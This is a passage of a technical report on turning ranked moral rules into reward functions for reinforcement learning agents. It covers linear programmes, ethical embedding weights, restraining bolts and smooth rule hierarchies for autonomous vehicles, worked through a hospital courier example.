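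To estimate how common inexpressible orderings are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function. Larger sets, and sets whose policies differed more from one another, were more likely to have none. More sets had a reward function when the acceptable policies only had to beat the rest than when they also had to tie for first place. A designer should therefore avoid demanding ties without a moral reason for them. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose. Random sets also lack the structure of moral rules, so the experiment cannot show how often a real moral ordering would have no reward function.

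### When the programme has no solution

A designer can still learn from a failed programme which moral requirements clash. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, use Gordan's theorem, which implies that strict linear constraints conflict exactly when some of them, added together with positive weights, cancel to zero. At the junctions, for example, adding "PS beats PP" to "SP beats SS" leaves zero on both sides, so the two constraints cannot both hold. The designer can then decide what to do about the clash.

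If the ordering is right but the state leaves out something morally relevant, the designer can enlarge the state. At the junctions, it is enough to record which group went first last time and reward the courier for letting the other group go first. A reward machine is a general way to do this. It is a small finite-state machine that tracks what has happened so far and determines the reward, and *FORM* (2025) describes its state as an external memory. This memory has a fixed size, so a reward machine cannot enforce a rule such as "by the end of the day, both groups have gone first equally often", which needs a count with no upper limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to tasks that involve counting. However, each extra yes-or-no fact held in memory can double the number of states, so ten can multiply it by 1,024.

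If the preferences themselves are inconsistent or noisy, the designer can relax the constraints. Nasipuri and colleagues do this for people's rankings of written answers. They describe each answer by a list of numerical features and score it as

score = θ · x + slack,

where x is the answer's features, θ the weights and the slack a correction for that one answer. An answer that everyone prefers, or that a majority prefers, must score higher by a fixed margin, and the programme minimises the total slack. Each weight has to stay between −1 and 1, because otherwise larger weights could make the same misfit look smaller. Majorities can also run in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The method drops enough majority comparisons to break every circle and keeps all the unanimous ones.

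The slack exists only for answers on the list, so a new answer gets its score from θ alone. This is a problem because the weights that need the least slack may put more pairs in the wrong order than other weights do. In one example with four answers, the weights that need the least slack (3.03) reverse four of the six pairs, while weights that need more (4.95) reverse only two. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each comparison that θ fails to satisfy by the margin.

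A test of this method used rankings of statements about 500 public questions, with four statements per question. The resulting weights reversed 1.39% of the comparisons, against 17.51% for a standard statistical fit with the same kind of linear reward. Minimising slack alone gave 1.59%, so most of the improvement came from writing the comparisons as constraints. These rates are weak evidence about how the reward would rank new statements, because they were measured on the comparisons the programme was fitting, and its 768 features gave it a lot of freedom to fit them. The best weights still reversed 0.44% of the unanimous preferences.

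Kim and colleagues relax a different kind of constraint. They learn from demonstrators who are all imperfect, and the designer declares how far from optimal each one may be. Each demonstrator rules out some rewards, and the programme keeps the rest. A constant reward always remains because it makes everyone optimal, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward that puts the demonstrators furthest above a policy known to be bad. They tested this in a grid with 20 shortcuts, using demonstrators who each knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the average shortfall of the truly best policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that treats frequent behaviour as good behaviour, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. This is encouraging for moral preferences because no single nurse or porter has to behave well in every situation.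 But somebody has to declare how imperfect each of them is, and declaring a demonstrator closer to optimal than they are can exclude the correct reward. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) includes a similar allowance, partly to absorb errors in estimating behaviour from limited data.

The last option is to use several rewards and set a minimum for each. Miura solves the two-state problem this way with a discount factor of 0.9. At the junctions, one reward gives 1 each time staff go first, and its discounted total must be at least 2. The other gives −1 each time, and its discounted total must be at least −8. Together they require the discounted number of times staff go first to be between 2 and 8. This number is 0 for PP and 10 for SS, so both fail. It is about 4.7 for PS and 5.3 for SP, so both pass. A courier that flips a coin at each junction averages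 5 and also passes, whether or not the designer considers that fair.

Miura proves that some set of rewards with minimum values can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from any unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy has the same visits as an unacceptable one. The proof may use a separate reward for every unacceptable policy, so the number of rewards could be very large. The agent also needs a learning algorithm that handles constraints, and the minimums do not rank the policies that meet them.

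### Choosing the smoothest solution

When the programme has a solution, it usually has infinitely many. Shi and Knox narrow the region of possible weights by asking people for further comparisons. Choosing among the remaining solutions can also make the reward easier to learn from.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit. About 5,000 of them made the intended policy optimal, but agents trained on these learned at very different speeds. Sowerby and colleagues then wrote a linear programme that maximises the action gap, the difference in value between the right action and the next best, with all rewards between −1 and 1. It also requires the right action to remain best when the agent discounts the future more heavily, so that the agent needs less foresight. Training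 with the resulting reward produced 88,364 correct choices in 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the grid's usual reward.

On a corridor of 60 cells, they found that rewards for intermediate goals should rise gradually as the agent approaches the end. A constant bonus at each intermediate goal made learning slower than no bonus. But when every cell could have its own reward, the programme produced a jagged solution that climbs, drops back and climbs again, because 59 large increases don't fit between −1 and 1. By their measure, the agent needed much less foresight with this reward than with the gradually rising one. Smoothness along a trajectory is therefore only a rough guide to how easily an agent learns. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) optimises more directly for learning, by choosing bounded rewards that are informative for the agent's current policy.

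Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, turn smoothness itself into a cost. Their aim is to make a learned reward easier for people to read. They define

smoothness cost = average of f(rₜ − rₜ₊₁)

sparsity cost = average of f(rₜ),

where rₜ is the reward at step t and f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). The smoothness cost is low when consecutive rewards are similar, and the sparsity cost is low when most rewards are near zero. They minimise one cost at a time, changing the reward only by potential-based shaping, so the order of the policies stays the same.

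Jenner and Gleave disguised a simple gridworld reward by adding shaping, and minimising either the sparsity cost or the smoothness cost recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations stayed noisy. On mountain car, a standard task in which a car must rock its way up a hill, the learned rewards became much simpler but kept some noise, and the sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in what the reward model learned. Smoothing that preserves the ordering can make such errors easier to see, but it cannot correct a wrong ordering.

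A designer can combine such a roughness penalty with the ordering constraints by fixing the margin and minimising the penalty. Without a fixed margin, shrinking all the rewards towards zero would make any reward function look smooth. The choice of penalty then strongly affects the result, as an example invented for this report shows. Five parking cells lie in a row leading away from an emergency exit. The courier chooses one and receives its score once. The last cell must score 4 more than the first.

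| Scores of the five cells | Sum of absolute steps | Sum of log(1 + step) | Sum of squared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4 |
| Cliff: 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 1.61 | 16 |

The sum of absolute steps is 4 for any scores that rise from 0 to 4 without falling, so it is the same for the gradual ramp and the cliff. The logarithmic penalty is lower for the cliff. That may suit Jenner and Gleave's purpose, since a single jump is easy to read, but a designer who wants smoothness across options needs the opposite. Minimising the sum of squared steps selects the ramp, because one large step adds more to that sum than several small ones with the same total. This makes the problem a quadratic programme instead of a linear one, but it is convex and solvers still handle it efficiently.

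Now suppose that the first two cells block the exit and the other three leave it clear. The designer requires a jump of at least 3 between the second cell and the third. The smoothest solution makes that jump exactly 3, and the other three steps share the remaining 1 equally, at one third each. The scores are 0, ⅓, 3⅓, 3⅔ and 4, and the sum of squared steps rises from 4 to about 9.33. For a required jump of m between 1 and 4, the sum is

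m² + (4 − m)²/3,

which shows how much smoothness the designer gives up for each increase in the moral margin.

A finer grid does not remove this penalty. If the same row has 40 steps instead of 4, the ramp's penalty falls from 4 to 0.4 because each step is a tenth as large. With the required jump, the penalty falls only from 9.33 to about 9.03. Almost all of it comes from the moral boundary, where the rewards of two neighbouring cells must differ by 3 however close together the cells are.

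## Computing penalties large enough to make the ethical objective win

Often the designer already has a task reward that works and wants to add a moral part to it. For the courier, the designer has a task value and a list of harms to subtract from it, but must still decide how large each penalty should be.

Let q be the penalty for blocking an exit and c the penalty for a collision. Of the three routes, the long one scores 5, the second 8 − q and the fast one 10 − 0.2c. The long route scores higher than the second only if q exceeds 3. If q is 3, the second route also scores 5, so it scores higher than the fast route only if c exceeds 25.

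The two penalties also depend on each other. The second route stays above the fast one only if c exceeds 10 + 5q. If a designer raises q to 10 as a precaution but leaves c at 30, the second route gets −2 and the fast route gets 4. The long route is still best, but the courier now has a reason to risk a collision rather than block an exit.

### The smallest weight that works

A real robot has too many policies to compare by hand. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, automate the calculation and call it an ethical embedding. The agent receives

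R = R₀ + w(R_N + R_E),

where R₀ is the task reward, R_N is a penalty for breaking norms, R_E is a reward for praiseworthy actions and w is the ethical weight. A policy is ethical if no other policy does better on either ethical part. It is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest task return of all the ethical policies. The algorithm looks for the smallest w at which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal.

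A large enough ethical weight always exists in a finite environment with at least one ethical policy. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and each unethical one has a lower ethical return than the ethical ones. For each unethical policy, some finite weight makes this ethical shortfall outweigh any gain on the task, and the largest of these weights works for all of them. Skalse and Abate's impossibility result does not apply because the embedding only has to rank the right policy first.

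The assumption that an ethical policy exists is restrictive. If the agent can do a good deed only by breaking a norm, no policy is best for both R_N and R_E. Enough good deeds would then outweigh a violation in the sum R_N + R_E.

The designer can find the weight with convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. It finds the best policies for all weights at once. Ordinary value iteration stores the best return available after taking each action in each state. It repeatedly replaces each stored number with the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the best numbers at the next states, until they converge.

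With two objectives, the best return depends on the weight, so the algorithm stores a set of pairs (task return, ethical return) instead of a single number. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the update. For each possible next state, the algorithm pools the pairs of all the actions available there. It then takes one pair from each pool, in every possible combination, and averages them using the probabilities of the next states. It discounts each average and adds the immediate rewards. Finally, it keeps only the pairs that are best for some weight, which form the convex hull.

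Suppose the courier could also use a service corridor, worth 7 with 0.1 expected collisions. Its score of 7 − 0.1c beats the fast route only when c is above 30 and the long route only when c is below 20. No value of c meets both conditions, so the corridor is never the best choice and the algorithm discards it.

Each surviving policy's score is a straight line in w, its task return plus w times its ethical return. More ethical policies have steeper lines, so they overtake the others as w grows. The designer needs only the most ethical policy on the hull and the runner-up. Their lines cross at

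w = (task return lost) / (ethical return gained),

and any larger weight makes the most ethical policy the only best one.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues test this on a small grid game. The agent finds garbage blocking its way and can push it aside, possibly onto another agent, or take it to a bin. It earns 20 for reaching its destination, −1 for every other step, 10 for binning the garbage and −10 for hitting the other agent with it. The discount factor is 0.7. Three policies survive on the hull:

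| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Take the garbage to a bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Moving from the middle policy to the last lowers task return by 0.84 and raises ethical return by 1.2, so the two policies score equally when the ethical weight is 0.84 / 1.2 = 0.7. With a weight of 0.71, an agent using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, settled on the last policy in under 1,500 episodes. This threshold has no moral meaning of its own, because it depends on the scale of the ethical returns. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) uses the same game with ethical returns a tenth as large, and the smallest weight there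 is 7.

The method uses the smallest weight to interfere as little as possible with the agent's task, but this leaves almost no margin. At 0.71, the binning policy scores 2.294 and the runner-up 2.282. Q-learning can separate the two in a tiny grid, but in a larger task an agent that stops slightly short of the optimum could easily end up with the runner-up. To get a margin of 0.5, the designer adds 0.5 to the numerator, which raises the weight to about 1.12.

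The smallest weight is also sensitive to errors in the estimated risks. A collision penalty of 26 is enough for the courier if the fast route has 0.2 expected collisions. If the true figure is 0.19, the fast route scores 5.06 and wins.

### Several values, several agents

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) adds linear programming to extend the embedding to several ranked values. Its example is an autonomous vehicle whose three values are safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own task). The vehicle learns different behaviour when the ranking changes.

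The hull can contain as many policies as the environment has deterministic ones, which is the main obstacle to solving larger problems. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) therefore avoids computing it. The method first trains a reference policy with an algorithm that gives the ethical objective strict priority, then searches for a weight with which ordinary training does about as well ethically. The search starts with the range from 0 to 10 and trains agents using the midpoint as the weight. It keeps the lower half of the range if the agents' total ethical return is within 4.0 of the reference policy's, and the upper half otherwise. Six rounds narrow the range to less than 0.2.

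They tested it on a game with more than 10⁶⁴ states. Five agents gather apples, and each needs 40 to survive. Efficient agents pick an apple in 85% of their attempts and inefficient ones in 15%, so the inefficient agents survive only if the others give to a shared donation box. An agent with enough apples earns an ethical reward of 0.7 for each apple it donates and loses 1 for each apple it takes from the box.

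| | Two efficient agents of five | Four efficient agents of five |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical weight found | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| Runs in which all five survive, with the ethical reward | 100% | 98% |
| Runs in which all five survive, without it | 10% | 66% |

This is a large improvement for seven training runs per version. But the reference policies' total ethical returns were only about 40 and 29, so a tolerance of 4.0 allows a shortfall of 10% to 14%. The survival rate also doesn't show that the weakest agent did worse. In the version with four efficient agents, the fifth had an average task return of −18.1, compared with −7.9 under the reference policy. Agents lose 1 for every step they spend below 40 apples, so it probably spent more steps below that level.

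The guarantee is also weaker with several agents. The aim is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues require only that at least one equilibrium be ethical, and a game can have others. They also found that weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' task return for very little ethical gain, so a designer cannot skip the search by picking a huge weight.

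### Norms written as violations

An ethical embedding starts from an existing ethical reward. For norms about the order of events, a program can generate that reward from a logical formula. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, took the idea from the device in Star Wars that keeps droids obedient. In their approach, an authority writes rules in temporal logic, a language for describing when things happen, and the agent earns extra reward for satisfying them.

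Rewarding compliance works badly for conditional norms because an agent can prolong its run to collect more rewards. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) penalise violations instead, but they had to tune the penalties by trial and error. Their 2025 paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, shows how to compute the penalties from a ranking of the norms. They call the result Ordered Normative Restraining Bolts.

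The designer writes each norm as a description of what breaking it looks like. Suppose the courier must keep its sample box shut while it carries a sample. It breaks this norm if

♢(carrying ∧ ¬shut),

meaning that at some point it is carrying a sample and the box is not shut. Suppose it must also deliver every sample it collects before noon. It breaks that norm if

♢(collected ∧ (¬delivered U noon)),

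meaning that at some point it collects a sample and then does not deliver it until noon has come.

A program translates each formula into an automaton, which tracks progress towards a violation as a reward machine tracks past events. For the deadline, the automaton starts in "nothing outstanding", moves to "sample outstanding" when the courier collects a sample, and moves back on delivery. If noon comes first, the automaton registers a violation, the courier receives the penalty, and the automaton resets to detect the next violation. If the duty is to maintain something until a deadline, the automaton instead stays in the same state, and each further step in breach counts as another violation.

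Each norm becomes a separate objective, with −1 for each violation. Convex hull value iteration finds the policies that are best for some set of penalties. The algorithm selects the policy among these with the fewest violations of the top norm, breaking ties by the next norm, and so on down the list. A linear programme then finds the penalties with the smallest total that make the selected policy beat every other policy on the hull by a margin ε.

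For the courier, the programme would return an exit penalty of 3 + ε and a collision penalty of 25 + 5ε. The long route then scores 5, and the other two routes both score 5 − ε. The programme puts the best route first but has no constraint on the order of the rest, so the designer has to add one.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that every policy optimal under the computed penalties has the fewest violations possible, in order of priority. This holds if the agent finds an optimal policy and the designer has ranked every norm against every other, although the researchers note that the method can extend to some partial orders. The designer also needs the environment's transition probabilities to compute the hull, even if the agent trains without them.

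"Fewest" refers to the expected discounted count. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now add slightly less to the count than one violation now. An agent can therefore lower this count by postponing violations, which few people would consider a moral improvement.

In the case studies, a merchant gathers wood and ore on a grid and sells them at a market. Bandits attack the merchant in dangerous areas, one of which lies on the way to the market.

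| Norms | Penalties | What the trained merchant did |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset (higher priority); stay out of dangerous areas | 15.5 and 57.5 | Crossed the dangerous area on its way and avoided another, although that one led to more resources |
| Stay out of dangerous areas; if attacked in one, hand over the goods | 2.9 and 67.7 | Handed over its goods where the environment forced it through, and avoided the other area |
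| Cut no wood, except that from step 15 it may cut some if it has none | 88.1, which the permission cancels | Left the first tree alone, cut the next one and then stopped |

In the first case the higher-ranked norm has the smaller penalty. This can happen because the penalty applies to each violation, so its size depends on the norm's rank, how much the agent gains from violating the norm, and how often it would do so. If the courier's fast route caused 2 expected collisions instead of 0.2, the collision penalty would only have to exceed 2.5, which is less than the exit penalty even though collisions rank higher.

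Keeping the objectives separate also makes norms easier to change. The designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero. This may require solving the linear programme again, but not recomputing the hull.

Even for this small map, computing the hull in the first case took about 2.5 hours on one processor core of a server with up to 256 GB of memory. Each norm's automaton also multiplies the number of states, as a reward machine's memory does. Neufeld and colleagues describe the computational demands as steep. Their agents store a separate value for every state and action, which is not feasible in complex environments, and they describe extending the method to neural networks as a major remaining step.

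### Why rare harms need enormous penalties

Suppose better sensors cut the expected collisions on the fast route from 0.2 to 0.002. The moral order of the routes stays the same, since collisions still take priority over everything else. With the exit penalty at 3, the collision penalty must now satisfy 10 − 0.002c < 5, so c must exceed 2,500. This threshold is 100 times higher than before because expected collisions fell by a factor of 100.

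The weight equals the task return lost divided by the harm avoided. The fast route gains 5 over the long one, so its expected penalty must exceed 5 however rarely the courier hits anyone, which means that rarer collisions require a larger penalty per collision. In a longer list of ranked rules, each penalty must also outweigh everything below it, so the penalties at the top can grow exponentially.

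Large, rare penalties are hard to learn from. If a trip can have at most one collision, a penalty of 25 with a collision risk of 0.2 gives the fast route's score a standard deviation of 10 from trip to trip. A penalty of 2,500 with a risk of 0.002 gives the same average score but a standard deviation of about 112, so the courier needs about 125 times as many trips to estimate the average equally well. At this lower risk, there is a 37% chance that the courier has had no collisions after 500 trips, and until it has one, the fast route appears to be worth 10.

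Designers can also use a very large penalty to check whether they intended the ordering to apply to rare collisions. A penalty of 2,500 makes 0.002 expected collisions as bad as losing 5 units of task value. Some designers who ranked collisions above speed would agree with that, while others had only common collisions in mind.

### When strict priority stops the agent

So far, the long route has carried no risk, which is impossible in a busy hospital. Suppose the long and second routes each have 0.0001 expected collisions per trip, or one in 10,000 trips, and the fast route has 0.002. The courier can also stay in its charging bay, where it does no work and hits nobody. Under strict priority, staying in the bay is now the best option. An ethical embedding would compute a collision penalty of just over 5 / 0.0001 = 50,000, and the courier would stop delivering samples. The calculation is correct,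 but the ordering is flawed because it lets any reduction in risk, however small, outweigh all the courier's useful work.

When Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant only the norm against dangerous areas, it circled near its home until the episode ended, because the way to the market led through a dangerous area. They solved the problem by ranking a duty to reach the market above that norm. This works in a game, but it makes reaching the market on time worth any amount of danger, and a hospital could not rank deliveries above avoiding collisions in the same way.

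One alternative is a threshold, a level of risk below which the designer treats all risks as equal. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent by Neufeld that applies this principle. The agent estimates expected violations and expected reward separately, then takes the action with the highest expected reward among those that do well enough on violations. It needs no enormous penalty because it never adds the two estimates together. However, this method changes how the agent chooses actions, so it doesn't help a designer who must deliver a single reward function for someone else's learning algorithm.

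With a threshold of 0.001 collisions per trip, the courier leaves its bay and still avoids the fast route. However, a thousand trips at 0.0009 each cause 0.9 expected collisions, even though every trip counts as safe. The threshold should therefore apply to a period of operation, such as a year, instead of a single trip. The threshold also creates a new discontinuity, since a faster route is preferred for its speed at a risk of 0.0009 but rejected outright at 0.0011.

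A designer can instead use a constraint, seeking the highest task return among policies with expected collisions capped at, say, 0.001. Training algorithms can enforce the cap by raising the penalty while the agent is over it and lowering the penalty when the agent is under it. Caps can also select policies that no weight would. With a cap of 0.1 and the routes' original risks, the service corridor is the best single route, although no penalty made it the best choice. As *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out, trying every weight finds only policies on the hull.

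A courier that tosses a coin between the fast and long routes does better still. It averages 7.5 in task value and 0.1 in collisions, so it meets the cap, but on half its trips it takes twice the permitted risk. The average does not show this, so the designer also has to check individual episodes.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that constraints cannot express an ordering between objectives. Under a cap of 0.001 collisions, a policy with none is rated no better than one with 0.0009. And if no policy meets all the caps, the constraints alone do not determine which cap to relax.

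With a tolerance, the designer measures risk from the lowest achievable level instead of from zero. The designer accepts every policy whose expected collisions are within 0.001 of the minimum, so at least one always qualifies, and then compares the accepted policies on the next rule. For the courier, the bay, the long route and the second route all pass on collisions. The second route is then eliminated because it blocks an exit, and the long route beats the bay on task value, as the designer wanted.

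The designer has to apply the tolerance to the whole set of options rather than to pairs. Suppose three corridors have 0, 0.0008 and 0.0016 expected collisions, and the riskier ones are faster. Compared in pairs, the 0.0008 corridor beats the risk-free one on speed because the difference in risk is within the tolerance. The 0.0016 corridor beats the 0.0008 one for the same reason. But the risk-free corridor beats the 0.0016 one because the difference between them exceeds the tolerance. These preferences form a cycle, which no reward function can represent.

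Measuring from the minimum of the whole set avoids the circularity but makes the ranking depend on which options are available. If the hospital closes the risk-free corridor, the minimum rises to 0.0008 and the 0.0016 corridor becomes acceptable. Variance voting has a similar flaw, as the doomsday button example showed.

After using a tolerance to select a policy on the hull, the designer can still write an ordinary reward that makes that policy optimal. With an exit penalty of 4, any collision penalty between about 2,600 and 50,000 makes the long route the best of the courier's four options. At 10,000, the long route scores 4, the second route 3, the bay 0 and the fast route −10. The long route would still score highest if all the true risks were three times the estimates or a third of them.

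## Turning ranked rules into one differentiable reward

A penalty must outweigh whatever the agent could gain by breaking the rule, so a penalty computed for one hospital may be too small in another. A car in traffic meets a new situation every fraction of a second and has no time to recompute its penalties from a list of policies. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by capping what each rule can contribute. The car earns a fixed number of points for each rule it satisfies and none for a rule it violates, so the designer can set the points once, from the ranking alone.

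### From a ranked list to a score

The method needs a number for each rule, called its robustness, which is positive if a trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it, and whose size shows by how much. If the courier must always stay at least 1 metre from people, the robustness is its smallest distance from anyone during the trip, minus 1. A smallest distance of 1.3 metres gives 0.3, and 0.6 metres gives −0.4. Veer and colleagues write their rules in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for measured quantities such as distance and speed, and use software that calculates each rule's robustness and its gradient.

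With N rules there are 2^N combinations of satisfied and violated rules. The rank of a trajectory is

rank = 2^N − Σ 2^(N−i) · step(ρᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the robustness of the i-th most important rule, and step(ρ) is 1 if ρ is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. Rank 1 is the best. Suppose the courier's rules are, in order, to keep expected collisions below 0.1 per trip, to block no exit and to arrive within ten minutes, and that only the long route is too slow.

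| Route | Rules satisfied | Rank | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Collisions, exits | 8 − 4 − 2 = 2 | 8.12 + 4.04 = 12.16 |
| Second | Collisions, time | 8 − 4 − 1 = 3 | 8.12 + 2.01 = 10.13 |
| Fast | Exits, time | 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 | 4.04 + 2.01 = 6.05 |

The points come from the rank-preserving reward,

R = Σ [ a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N ], with a > 2.

Veer and colleagues use a = 2.01, which makes three rules worth 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 points. The terms ρᵢ/N add up to the average robustness, which breaks ties between trajectories that satisfy the same rules.

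The sum respects the ranking because each rule is worth more than all the lower rules together, by enough that the tie-breaker cannot reverse the order. The highest-ranked rule that only one of two trajectories satisfies earns that trajectory a^k points, for some k. The other trajectory can earn at most a + a² + … + a^(k−1) from the lower rules, which is never more than a^k − a. The tie-breaker cannot close the remaining gap of a, because each robustness has to lie between −a/2 and a/2, so the two averages differ by less than a. With three rules, the lower two are worth 6.05 together, which is less than the 6.11 left after subtracting a from the top rule's value.

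This reward is useless to an optimiser that follows gradients, because the step function is flat everywhere except at its jump. Veer and colleagues therefore replace step(ρ) with a sigmoid,

sigmoid(cρ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−cρ)),

which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. In their example c is 30, so about nine-tenths of the climb happens between robustness −0.1 and 0.1. They also squeeze every robustness into the range from −1 to 1, using a scale chosen for each kind of measurement, so that the values stay within the limits of the theorem.

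### A driving planner that uses the reward

The smooth reward still has many local maxima, which are plans that no small change improves even though a very different plan would be better. Suppose the courier's plan brings it too close to a person, and the only way round crosses the exit zone. With the collision rule first and the exit rule second, the current plan has robustness (−0.5, 0.2) and scores about 1.86. A better plan, at (0.2, −0.5), stays clear of the person and scores 3.88. Halfway between them, at (−0.15, −0.15), the plan violates both rules and scores −0.08, so an optimiser that always moves uphill would never reach the better plan.

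Veer and colleagues' planner therefore works in two stages. It first builds a catalogue of coarse trajectories from six combinations of accelerating or braking with steering left, right or straight. It holds each combination for two time steps and branches five times, which gives 6⁵ = 7,776 trajectories. On a graphics processor, it takes less than 0.04 seconds to pick the one with the highest reward. Ten steps of gradient ascent then refine that trajectory. The car carries out only the first action before planning again.

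The paper tests the planner in six simulated scenarios. When a stationary car blocked the lane, the planner overtook through the next lane if that was free and used the shoulder if it was not. If its own car was moving slowly enough to stop in time, it stopped, because the minimum-speed rule ranks below the rules about lane lines. Planning took about 0.09 to 0.1 seconds on average and 0.133 seconds at worst, hence the reported rate of 7 to 10 plans per second. The settings stayed the same throughout, apart from an extra rule for stop signs. But the planner was given the other vehicles' future movements, the timings come from one run per scenario, and the paper doesn't compare it with other planners.

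Much of the success probably comes from the catalogue. Choosing the best of 7,776 trajectories requires no gradient, so that stage could use the exact reward, including its jumps. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no catalogue and has to find the right region by exploring. Other methods use a ranked list for hierarchical potential-based shaping or, as in HERON, to label comparisons for preference learning.

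### Why no continuous reward keeps the ranking exactly

The sigmoid changes the ranking near a rule's boundary, and so would any other continuous replacement. A short proof needs only two rules. Suppose a continuous reward R always gives better-ranked trajectories higher scores. A trajectory with robustness (0, −½) satisfies the top rule, and one with (−e, ½) violates it, however small e is. So

R(0, −½) > R(−e, ½) for every e > 0.

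Because R is continuous, the right-hand side approaches R(0, ½) as e shrinks to zero, so R(0, −½) is at least R(0, ½). This is a contradiction, because a trajectory with (0, ½) satisfies both rules and must score strictly more than one with (0, −½).

The proof works whether a robustness of exactly zero counts as satisfied or as a violation, with a mirror-image argument covering the second case. It assumes that the agent can get arbitrarily close to the boundary. If the courier can only park in marked bays, none within 10 centimetres of the exit zone, a continuous reward can rank all the bays correctly.

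A full lexicographic order is harder still, because it compares how much trajectories violate each rule, not just whether they do. Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function, even a discontinuous one, can reproduce such an order on pairs of real numbers. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli, 2024) applies this result to driving rules.

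No single real-valued score can give one real-valued quantity strict priority over another. Suppose one did. For each value x of the more important quantity, the pair (x, 1) would score higher than (x, 0), and the scores between them would form an interval. Intervals for different values of x could not overlap, because x takes priority. Every interval contains a fraction, so each real number x would have its own fraction. This is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

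Penlington and colleagues reply that computers store numbers with limited precision, so that only countably many levels occur and a score does exist. A designer can also get round Debreu's result by making only the upper levels countable. If the courier counts collisions in whole numbers and ranks equal counts by travel time t, then

score = −collisions + 1/(1 + t)

reproduces the lexicographic order exactly, even though time is continuous. The score still drops suddenly whenever the count rises.

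### How far from the boundary the order holds

The proof says that a continuous reward must fail somewhere but not how badly. With a = 2.01, c = 30 and two rules, the smooth reward reverses the order of these trajectories:

| Robustness | Rule satisfied | Exact reward | Smooth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, −0.5) | The top one only | 3.80 | 2.08 |
| (−0.01, 0.5) | The lower one only | 2.26 | 3.97 |

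This close to its boundary, the top rule adds 57% of its points when satisfied and 43% when violated. The difference is only 0.6 points, far less than the lower rule adds.

To find where the order returns, let one trajectory satisfy the top rule by m and violate the lower rule as badly as possible, and let the other do the reverse. Their robustness is (m, −1) and (−m, 1). The correct one scores higher when

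4.04 · tanh(15m) + m > 3.01,

which requires m to be at least about 0.062. If both rules stay at least this far from their boundaries, all four ranks come out in the right order. What 0.062 means physically depends on the scale. If the designer divides distances by 2 metres before squeezing them, it is about 12 centimetres, which may be acceptable for an exit line and unacceptable for a person's foot.

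Raising c shrinks this margin but makes the reward steeper. The slope is greatest at the top rule's boundary, where it is a^N · c/4 + 1/N. This is about 31 for two rules and about 8,100 for ten, because with ten rules the top one is worth 1,076 points. The margin also grows with the number of rules. With ten, the top rule needs a distance of about 0.18 to take priority over the rest, and keeping all 1,024 ranks in order requires about 0.25 on every rule.

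A different curve would not remove this trade-off. Let V be the most that the lower rule can add to the score while the top rule is violated by m. For the order to hold at that distance, (m, −1) must score higher than (−m, 1), which scores V more than (−m, −1). The score must therefore rise by more than V between (−m, −1) and (m, −1), a distance of 2m, so the slope exceeds V/(2m) somewhere. Here V is 3.01 and m is 0.062, so any continuous reward with the same V needs a slope of at least 24, which is not far below the sigmoid's 31.

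Away from the boundary, by contrast, the sigmoids are too flat. At robustness (−0.5, −0.5), they contribute less than 0.0001 to the slope, so almost all of the gradient comes from the tie-breaker, which weights both rules equally. An agent that badly violates both rules therefore learns almost nothing about which to fix first.

An agent that chooses partly at random may not need the sigmoid, because its expected return can change smoothly even where the reward jumps. The exact reward keeps single trajectories in the right order, but it may not rank policies correctly, because the points were chosen without considering risk.

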